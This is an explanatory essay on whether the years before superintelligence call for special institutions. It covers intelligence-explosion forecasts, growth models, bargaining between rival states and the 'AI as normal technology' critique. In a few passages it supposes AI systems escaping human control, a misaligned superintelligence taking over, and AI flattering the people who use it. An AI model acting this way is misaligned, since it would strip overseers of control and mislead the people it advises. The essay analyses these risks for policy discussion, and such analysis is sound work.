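# Does the period before superintelligence call for its own institutions and policies?

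## What "the period before superintelligence" means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to. The period before superintelligence is the time until someone succeeds. Some researchers, company leaders and governments argue that decisions made in this period will matter unusually much and be unusually hard to reverse. If they are right, the period may need its own institutions and policies, such as compulsory tests of new models or plans for sudden job losses. Critics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", to which societies can adapt at roughly their usual pace.

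### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about as well as skilled humans across most cognitive work. People use the term loosely. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI evaluation group METR, gave the careers organisation 80,000 Hours an example. At a panel in New York in 2024, the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can, and about seven of the ten speakers expected it by 2030. Eight of the ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra pressed some of them on the tension between these two predictions, they switched to saying that AGI more or less exists already.

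*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives firmer definitions. In it, AGI means a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than "skilled". An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem.

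A machine that matched human experts in every field without beating them would fall between the two definitions. So someone who means "better than any individual expert" by superintelligence will date the end of the period earlier than someone who uses the DeepMind threshold. There is also no natural line to look for. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, based on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's average performance over all computable tasks that gives simpler tasks more weight. They add that people might not readily recognise a superintelligence, since no benchmark yet measures general ability above the human level.

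Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more with the next generation. How fast this could go depends on whether progress raises its own growth rate. If capability *x* grows at a constant rate, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, growth is exponential and *x* is finite at every date. If each gain also raises the rate, as in d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², then *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(*kx*₀). Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and no physical system reaches one. Even if AI did all the thinking, experiments would still take time, energy, money and computing power, and constraints like these typically bend such curves into an S-shape. Nobody knows at what point on the curve they would start to slow AI research.

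An intelligence explosion is any very rapid rise in capability that comes from recursive self-improvement or a huge growth in AI research labour. The rise need not be infinite. In Cotra's version, the progress one would have expected over ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months.

The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't. In *Technological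 Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected that, as it approached, automation would take over increasingly high-level work and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He argued that competition would defeat any ban but that people could still set the initial conditions, though he admitted it might not be clear how best to do so.

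Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind suspect that, if progress keeps accelerating, AI may bring a series of transformative changes, with breakthroughs in one field of science and technology after another, rather than the single great event that Good and Vinge pictured. Falling costs could spread the changes out further, even if the best models stopped improving. The researchers assume, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. A task that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and about $15,000 in eight. A few rich organisations would have each capability first and nearly everyone would have it later, so an institution designed for a single arrival date would be poorly suited to both stages.

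### A period named after an event that may never come

Taken literally, "the period before superintelligence" covers all of history so far, including the Roman Republic and 1995. The name also depends on an event that may not happen. Historians could speak of the interwar years only once the second war had begun, but people who speak of the pre-superintelligence period are naming it before the event that would end it.

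Superintelligence may never arrive. Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI is less likely to stop exactly at the human level than to either stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. If it stalls, then at least for a long while the period has no end and there is no superintelligence for it to precede. In Vinge's description of a stall, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further.

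Counting back from the end therefore gives no usable definition. A useful definition has to name something that is different during the period, preferably something people could notice at the time. This might be the speed of change, the difficulty of undoing mistakes, or the share of AI research done by AI. One of the more helpful definitions is based on decisions.

### Decisions spread over time

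*What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, a forum post from January 2023, has readers imagine every decision that affects how transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) turns out. Some of these decisions matter more than others, and some are easier to influence. The post is abstract, but a reader's comment gives examples: OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, an engineer's choice of the reward a model learns to pursue, a company's choice to reveal or conceal a new capability, and a legislature's choice of AI rules.

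The post has no formula, but one makes the idea easier to handle. For a person *p* and a year *t*, let

W(*p*, *t*) = Σ importance(*d*) × influence(*p*, *d*),

where the sum runs over the decisions *d* that fall in that year. Years in the past score zero, because nobody can influence them any more. The value also depends on the person. A minister's adviser and an engineer at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models of the day) have different curves, perhaps with peaks in different years. Crunch time, in this sense, is a concentrated stretch of important decisions that people can still influence. It may or may not occur.

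The author sketches several shapes the curve might take but leaves their policy lessons mostly unstated, though these differ a good deal. If there is one tall peak some years ahead, it makes sense to save money, staff and political capital for it. If there are several peaks, a permanent body that can respond repeatedly is worth more than a single emergency plan. If the curve slopes gently downwards as humanity loses power over events, waiting for the big moment is about the worst thing to do, since influence shrinks with every year of delay. If the peak has already passed, the most important choices have been made and what remains is to manage their results. The curve might also end in a cliff, where one decision settles everything and no more follow because somebody or something has taken over.

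Where a peak is likely, the author sees three uses for the concept. It helps people judge when to stop building up their position and start using it. It summarizes a great deal of information about the world in two words. It also helps many people act at the same time, which could matter a lot if the period is short.

The concept of crunch time misleads when it lumps together things that have little in common. A crunch time that lasts a day and depends on one person's choice is almost nothing like one that lasts five years and involves thousands of people. It can also be hard to know whether crunch time has started. If an observer's probability that it has started jumps from 5% to 65%, the observer can act on that, but if the probability hovers at 48% for years, the concept is no help in deciding when to act. The author thinks long uncertainty is quite possible, because key facts may be private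 to one company and because, as of early 2023, the author had seen no work on which concrete signs would mark the start. This is a reason to keep plans "in drawers" for particular events, since such plans are useful whatever shape the curve has.

It is also not obvious that influence peaks near the end. *Slowing AI*, a short post on the same question, places crunch time shortly before developers deploy the critical models. By then stronger AI can help with safety research, people know better what the dangerous systems look like, and governments may be paying attention. But the field is also more crowded, so each participant may have less influence. The post concludes that time near the end is "roughly" more valuable, by an unclear amount, and that much depends on whether the people involved realise they are near the end.

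### Crunch time, adolescence and perils

Cotra uses "crunch time" more narrowly. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Cotra defines it as the period that starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research and development at the leading company, and ends with superintelligence that humans can no longer control. Cotra says this period might last about twelve months by default. It is distinctive because people would have an enormous supply of capable AI labour and still be in charge of it. They could move that labour from making AI stronger to protecting society from what comes next, for instance by repairing software vulnerabilities or preparing for engineered diseases.

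An advantage of this definition is that someone could check it, but the evidence would be inside a company with commercial reasons to keep quiet. The window might also not exist. Cotra concedes that nobody would have time to respond if AI went from a threshold of generality to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks, and that AI which excelled only at AI research would be of little help with defence.

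*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes its name for the period from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. In the film, an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei believes humanity is now entering this "rite of passage", and that it will end either with a civilisation that has dealt with the risks and enjoys the benefits, or with "slavery and destruction".

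Cotra's period ends when AI reaches a certain level of capability, but Amodei's ends with an outcome. He describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks at a time, and running in millions of copies. Many people would call that superintelligence, but Amodei places its arrival in the middle of adolescence. Most of the dangers he lists, from AI with hostile goals to mass unemployment, become acute once it is here. His metaphor also implies that the period is unavoidable, since everyone who grows up goes through adolescence. Amodei, whose company builds the technology, does call the passage inevitable and stopping untenable. Readers who think societies could decline to build such systems have reason to reject the name along with the argument. He is more guarded about timing, and grants that AI may not advance anywhere near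 as fast as he imagines.

The "time of perils" is the widest of these terms. Sagan used it in the 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*, and philosophers who study human extinction have adopted it for the hypothesis that the risk of catastrophe is high now but will fall to a low level, and stay there, if humanity survives this period. The period begins when humans acquire the means to destroy themselves, which most writers date to the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and ends when better safeguards or settlements beyond Earth permanently reduce the risk. AI is one of several perils in this account, but it could also be the remedy. Good began his 1965 article by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

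The names cover very different lengths of time. The perils last something like a century, adolescence an unstated number of years, and Cotra's crunch time about one year. Governments often need years to set up a new agency, so if they start when Cotra's crunch time begins, the agency will probably be too late. This is one reason the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse want some preparation to begin well before then. The term "pre-superintelligence period" covers both the run-up and the crunch time.

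### Four separate claims

People who say that "we are in the period before superintelligence" usually mean several things at once:

1. Superintelligence may come fairly soon.
2. The time before it is unusually consequential.
3. That time has begun.
4. Ordinary institutions cannot cope with it.

How much the years before superintelligence matter doesn't depend only on how soon it arrives. Even if it is near, there may be little left to influence if competition between companies and countries determines the result whatever anyone decides, and fewer decisions are important if safe AI turns out to be easy to build. Choices made now about who owns the computing power, or who may see inside the companies, could set a course that later generations find hard to change, even if superintelligence is fifty years away.

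Whether the time has begun depends heavily on which definition one uses. Amodei says that it is beginning. Cotra, speaking three months before his essay appeared, treated crunch time as still ahead, and the two of them need not disagree about a single fact. (Strictly, the question of a beginning arises only if there is a consequential period to begin.)

The claim about institutions most directly supports creating new ones, but it could be false even if everything else on the list is true. Existing regulators, courts and legislatures might manage, perhaps with more staff and better information. They might also fail long before superintelligence, if today's AI abilities become as cheap as Genewein and colleagues calculate and millions of people start to use them at once. We couldn't tell which will happen even from a good forecast that superintelligence is five years away.

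## The argument that some preparation cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They say work on some of the resulting problems must start beforehand, because ordinary institutions will be too slow and superintelligence may arrive too late to help or be controlled by the wrong people. Most of the urgency disappears if progress doesn't accelerate this way, so their case for early work depends heavily on their argument that it could.

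### How research effort could jump

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use a figure of 4%. For AI, they multiply several growth rates from early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, so "effective" training compute was growing more than tenfold a year. They estimate that running a model of fixed ability gets cheaper at about the same pace. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. The stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

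A 25-fold rise in a year is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth in human effort. This is the basis for their claim that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. The figure compares yearly growth rates, so it doesn't mean that AI does 500 times as much research as people do, or that science would go 500 times faster. It also depends on how one measures growth. On these numbers, AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every eighteen years, a ratio of roughly 80. That is still enormous, and using it instead of 600 would not weaken the argument.

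While AI contributes only a tiny share of all research, hardly anyone would notice even growth like this, because it barely changes the total. Suppose human effort is 100 units and AI effort is 0.01. The total is about 104 after one year and 114 after two. In the third year it more than doubles, to 269, and in the fourth it reaches about 4,000. The jump comes when AI effort roughly equals human effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades and possible within a few years.

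In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing for lack of electricity just as AI matches human researchers, and AI never gets into a loop of improving its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, which makes it about ten million times larger after a decade. The argument therefore doesn't need the trends of early 2025 to continue for ever, nor does it need recursive self-improvement, though they give roughly even odds that a software loop would accelerate progress further.

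### From more research to more progress

The weakest step is the next one, from more research labour to more technology. Ten million times the research would not bring ten million times the progress. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. And the easy ideas go first, so later ones take more work, which is the "fishing out" effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both into a standard equation from growth economics:

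growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They take λ = 0.75 for stepping on toes and β = 2.4 for fishing out. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Then, because ideas keep getting harder to find, it must grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The product is about 620. Ten million is far more than that, and on this equation the conservative scenario yields over three hundred years of progress in ten.

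That wide margin depends on applying the equation far outside the range in which anyone has observed it. The effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, compared with the ten-million-fold increase considered here. MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative, for which they thank the economist Philip Trammell, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because AI researchers quickly finish everything they can do in parallel and then have to wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. In this version, a tenfold speed-up needs an initial jump of about 160,000-fold rather than 21.5-fold. Ten million would still be enough, but only because this version omits fishing out entirely. They write in a footnote that once they put it back, the case "no longer seems clear", a concession that matters more than most of the figures in the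 main text.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to ten thousand-fold. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. This argument holds only if the fast fields do not depend on slow tasks. In the model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), essential tasks that lag behind take up a growing share of the effective cost of research and eventually determine the overall pace. For institutions, which fields speed up matters more than the average, because a century of progress in weapons would trouble governments more than a century of progress in pure mathematics.

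More recent evidence mostly concerns research on AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report estimates of the "returns to research effort" between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Anything above 1 means that fully automated research would keep accelerating. If returns stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The researchers stress that the data are limited, and that shortages of computing power or training data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs of three months or more could all slow this acceleration. Returns are much less favourable in the wider economy. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's own parameters, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about a quarter,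 so their argument relies on a very large quantity of effort.

The time each round of improvement takes also limits how fast AI can improve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time from one AI system to its successor shrinks rapidly towards zero. This counts against the most extreme versions of an intelligence explosion, but not against the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind.

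Forecasters are more doubtful. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasting experts gave an 18% chance that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two, even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not". The questions differ, since the forecasters were judging only AI progress over the next few years, but the gap in confidence is large. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that certainty isn't necessary. They argue that much of the preparation costs little if the explosion never comes, and that it has to be done in advance, just as people have to buy home insurance before a fire.

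### What would not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. In that compressed decade, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 13 days in 1962 when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

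Faster technological change is a problem because people don't speed up with it. If everything sped up tenfold, Kennedy would also think ten times faster and history would come out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this mismatch asymmetric acceleration. They also ask readers to imagine that the technology of the past century arrives on its actual dates, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

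Institutions' schedules don't speed up automatically either. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times faster, a one-month delay would hold up about as much progress as a ten-month delay does now.

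The missile crisis illustrates the pressure leaders would face, but a real crisis in an accelerated decade need not be over in 31 hours. Leaders would be the same sort of people as today's, so they would still need days to consult and negotiate. But crises would come more often and involve weapons that nobody had had time to understand, and machines would set some of the deadlines.

The imbalance may also favour threats over defences. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital and might keep pace with each other. Ord expects acceleration to favour the processes that create risk, such as growth in AI capabilities, over safety research and careful deliberation inside companies.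 These are arguments about bottlenecks, not measurements, and AI advice would speed up some of the human side as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advice to help significantly, but they still think that human brains and official schedules would hold decisions back. (People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy would say that society will get its time to adjust anyway.)

### The problems a fast decade would bring

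A grand challenge, in MacAskill and Moorhouse's terms, is a development that forces a consequential decision that is hard to reverse. Their list is long:

- AI systems that escape human control
- new weapons, such as engineered diseases, drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals
- rulers or companies that use loyal automated armies and bureaucracies to seize power
- technology that lets a regime make its values permanent
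- the welfare and legal rights of digital minds
- the ownership of resources in space
- competition that rewards the most reckless countries and companies
- AI persuasion that damages public reasoning

They also count opportunities among the challenges, since a society could become very rich and share the wealth badly, or have excellent advice and ignore it. They expect other challenges that nobody has thought of, just as a diligent forecaster in 1925 would have missed most of what happened in the following century.

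Many of these problems are not about the design of AI, just as most of the troubles of the Industrial Revolution, they point out, were not about steam engines. If that is right, an agency that tests AI models would cover only part of the list. The rest would fall to people who work on space law, arms control or constitutional limits on government, many of whom don't think of AI as their subject.

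### The case for leaving it to superintelligence

The strongest objection is that nearly all of this preparation can wait, because most of the challenges will arise only once superintelligence exists. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and plans for space law will not matter. If it is aligned, it will solve the other problems better than people could today. On this view, only alignment is worth working on now.

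MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a scientist who searches for new drugs by hand today will help patients only until the AI arrives and produces far more. As a general rule, however, deferral depends on two large assumptions. The first is that nothing decisive happens before superintelligence can help. The second is that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence will use it on everyone's problems, which could fail because a system can be perfectly aligned with a dictator.

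Some challenges probably come early. AI might damage public debate before anyone can use AI to repair it. A small group might also use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or a company. Nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes before that of AI taking over by itself, since a takeover is surely easier when the AI is helping people who already have some power. The claim is plausible, but it compares two events that have never happened.

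In other cases the right early step is to postpone the problem itself. For example, countries could agree that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval. People would then have time to consult superintelligent advisers before making a choice that might last for ever. This only works if somebody negotiates the delay first.

### Precedents, treaties and terms of office

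The best chance to deal with a problem can pass before the problem arises. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A new one could therefore still be in force when companies begin to mine asteroids on a large scale.

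If early rules last 60 years, so do early mistakes, and today's negotiators know very little about the industries they would be regulating. That is a reason to prefer rules that expire or that take effect only after a stated event. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention both kinds for space, including restrictions that apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun.

Other opportunities to prepare will be lost because the preparation takes a long time. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty or build an institution, and superintelligence might not shorten this much, since the delay comes largely from having to win other people's consent. Officials also need time to learn. If humans are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, they will make some of the most important decisions in history with whatever background knowledge they already have.

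Terms of office are an especially awkward source of delay. Politicians usually serve for years at a time, chief executives often do too, and replacing either can take months or longer. Crunch time in Ajeya Cotra's sense would last about a year, and a one-year period starting at a random moment has only a one-in-four chance of including a US presidential inauguration. So the same president would probably serve throughout, and voters would have made their choice before they knew that the winner would govern during crunch time.

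MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should act now to put responsible leaders in place. This advice is hard to use because nearly everyone believes their own side's candidates are the responsible ones. The timing argument also supports limits on what any leader can do, and these don't depend on guessing who will be in office.

### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

One opportunity for agreement exists only while nobody knows who will win the race for superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this situation to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing their own place under them. Before anyone has won, the United States and China could promise that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to them than a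 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a share *s* of the world's future resources at √*s*, so that each extra slice is worth less to it than the one before. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.20, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, so the sharing deal is more than twice as good. The government would accept as little as 4%, since √0.04 = 0.20. In general, a government with these values that puts its chance of winning at *p* will accept any guaranteed share of at least *p*².

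If two rivals agree about the odds, their minimum demands are *p*² and (1 − *p*)². Unless one side is certain to win, these add up to less than the whole, leaving 2*p*(1 − *p*) to bargain over.

| What the rivals believe | A's minimum | B's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think A has a 50% chance | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Both think A has an 80% chance | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Both think A has a 95% chance | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
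| Both know that A has won | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each thinks its own chance is 90% | 81% | 81% | None: the demands total 162% |

The range of deals that rivals would accept shrinks as it becomes clearer who is ahead, and it is small well before anyone has won. If governments wait until superintelligence looks close, one of them may therefore have little left to gain from an agreement.

Acting early is not enough if both sides are overconfident. When each rival believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands at least 81%, and no division can satisfy both, however far off superintelligence may be. Equally confident rivals can reach a deal only if each puts its own chances at about 71% or less. Trustworthy comparisons of the two countries' progress could help, because rivals who accept the same estimate, even a lopsided one, have more room for a deal than rivals who are both overconfident.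 But if both already believe the odds are even, evidence that one is far ahead makes agreement harder.

The surplus from a deal depends heavily on the utility function. A government that values resources in proportion to its share accepts nothing below *p*, which leaves no surplus. One that cares mainly about dominance might value a share *s* at *s*². At even odds it would demand at least 71%, and two such governments could never agree. The example also leaves out war and careless development, which could make a race worse for both sides and so make them more willing to compromise.

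Even when both rivals want a deal, the winner might break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments are very hard to make, and suggest that AI itself could help. But the square roots don't capture the problem of timing. Rivals have the most reason to sign while the outcome is uncertain, but the AI that could help enforce their promises may not be ready until one of them is clearly ahead.

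The same reasoning applies inside a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no person or small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Later, some people will see that they could gain from such a takeover, and they will have a motive to resist restrictions and more power to do so.

### Who gets superintelligent advice, and when

Even someone who wants to leave every hard question to superintelligence has work to do now, because that plan succeeds only if the right people get good advice early enough and act on it.

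Researchers can get useful AI advice on a particular problem sooner if they prepare by collecting specialised data and writing well-defined questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a few months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, since the help might then arrive before the challenge instead of after it. When they were writing, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Rules on procurement and data privacy could also keep leaders from using advanced AI at a critical moment, unless someone changes those rules in advance.

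Leaders may also not want good advice, even when they can get it. They could already listen to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. An AI that flatters its user would make this worse, while one that questions the user's assumptions might help if leaders chose to use it. Developers settle some of this in a model specification, a document that describes how an AI system should behave. They can specify, for instance, whether the system should help a politician grab power when no law forbids it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such choices to carry over to superintelligent advisers, though nobody can yet check whether they will.

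Access to superintelligent advice also matters, because if only a few company heads or officials have it, everyone else will struggle to hold them to account. Wider access would spread power but could also spread dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want broad access with exceptions. The problem of choosing those exceptions comes early.

### What can wait

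MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that waiting is right for some of the grand challenges they list. Nanotechnology and technology that reshapes human preferences will probably come late in the intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for either now. They would still like a few people to develop expertise, in case these technologies affect other challenges.

A later forum post, *Which questions can't we punt?*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author, makes a stronger case for deferral. There are more open questions about AI strategy than people to study them, and AI will eventually supply far more research capacity. Work done today could then turn out to be orders of magnitude less valuable, unless it helps before that point or brings it closer. The three writers would concentrate on an early period that ends shortly after the capacity for strategic research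 has grown a hundredfold. Their rough guess is that this period will last five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15. They would presume that questions about space governance, AI welfare and the alignment of superintelligence can wait, unless someone has a specific reason to think one is urgent. They still recommend a small amount of low-effort analysis, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

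Both positions treat public reasoning and the concentration of power as urgent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that society cannot wait to find out which of its checks and balances will stop working. The two positions disagree mainly about subjects such as space. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists space governance among the projects that Forethought is actively pursuing.

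Part of that disagreement comes from treating research and agreements alike. A research question can wait if AI will later answer it quickly. But a treaty needs the consent of other governments, and if they are about to sign one anyway, waiting means accepting terms that could have been influenced. The case for deferral is therefore stronger for the theory of how to divide up galaxies than for a clause in the next space treaty.

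*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay revised in March 2026, raises the separate doubt that even if these problems can't wait, research may not solve them in time. One alternative is to pause AI development. Another is to build human-level assistants, use them to work on the problems, and only then decide about superintelligence. In a version under an earlier title, *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, the writer adds that this second plan makes it critically important to pause successfully before an intelligence explosion starts. A pause would require people with the authority to stop development and a way to verify compliance. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. A government planning to rely on human-level assistants would therefore need to start work on the pause well before it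 had them.

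## Arguments that the period is not special, or that calling it special does harm

If a government creates the means to pause AI development and is wrong about superintelligence, it will have restricted a useful technology for no benefit. It may also have created powers that remain in place after it corrects the mistake. Some critics of early preparation think this outcome is the more likely one, and others think that nobody can prepare usefully until people know more.

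### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against treating the period as special in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and expect AI to bring changes on that scale, but over decades, which would give institutions time to respond.

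They separate four stages that people often group together as "AI progress". Methods are the models and what they can do. Applications are the products that companies build from them, such as coding agents. Adoption begins when people and firms use those products. Adaptation, the slowest stage, is when organisations, professions and laws change to suit the technology. For example, factory owners gained little from simply replacing their steam engines with electric power. The larger gains took about 40 years, because owners first had to rearrange their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July 2026, Narayanan said that adaptation to AI had not really started, even in software engineering.

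Better models would not necessarily shorten these stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours because it could play against itself at no risk to anyone. Developers of self-driving cars also improve their systems by driving and collecting data, but they have needed over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Much of the knowledge in a hospital or law firm is unwritten, so some of this learning has to happen separately in each organisation. Reliability also lags behind ability. Narayanan's team at Princeton compared models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always fails on the same 30% of tasks, a firm can use it for the rest, but it is far less useful if it fails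 unpredictably on any task.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject superintelligence as a guide to policy. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, because they don't think intelligence is a single scale on which species and machines can be ranked. People get most of their power from tools, which make a modern person "superintelligent" next to a distant ancestor with much the same brain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and they expect AI alone to win at relatively few real-world tasks. For example, they predict that it will not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections, because chance limits forecasters more than intelligence does. A very capable system would still need someone to give it money, access or authority, and they would put the safeguards there.

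They conclude from this that governments should favour resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, over nonproliferation, which restricts who may have powerful AI. They admit that the choice is a dilemma. If AI is a normal technology, freely available models help defenders and spread power, but the same models would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They also don't think governments can settle the matter by weighing probabilities, because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model from which to derive them. They prefer policies such as early warning systems, which would help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved false, to policies such as licences to build AI, which would do harm in that case.

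The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of accuracy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant trained teams with good tools, not unaided brains. But this answer works only while the people still contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Whether the same will happen in AI research is a factual question that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

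Their position on recursive self-improvement has also shifted. In the guide they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to it, and added in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. Five months later the policy writer Dean Ball reported, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, that the leading American laboratories had begun automating large parts of their research. In the July keynote Narayanan took self-improvement seriously but denied that it leads automatically to superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medical treatment would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

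Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity. Four months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi recounts in *AI #196*. A computer can check a proof, so the result fits Narayanan's view that AI does best where answers are verifiable, but it is strong evidence against his view that models were so far from such feats. Others doubt a runaway explosion for reasons that don't depend on slow adoption. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

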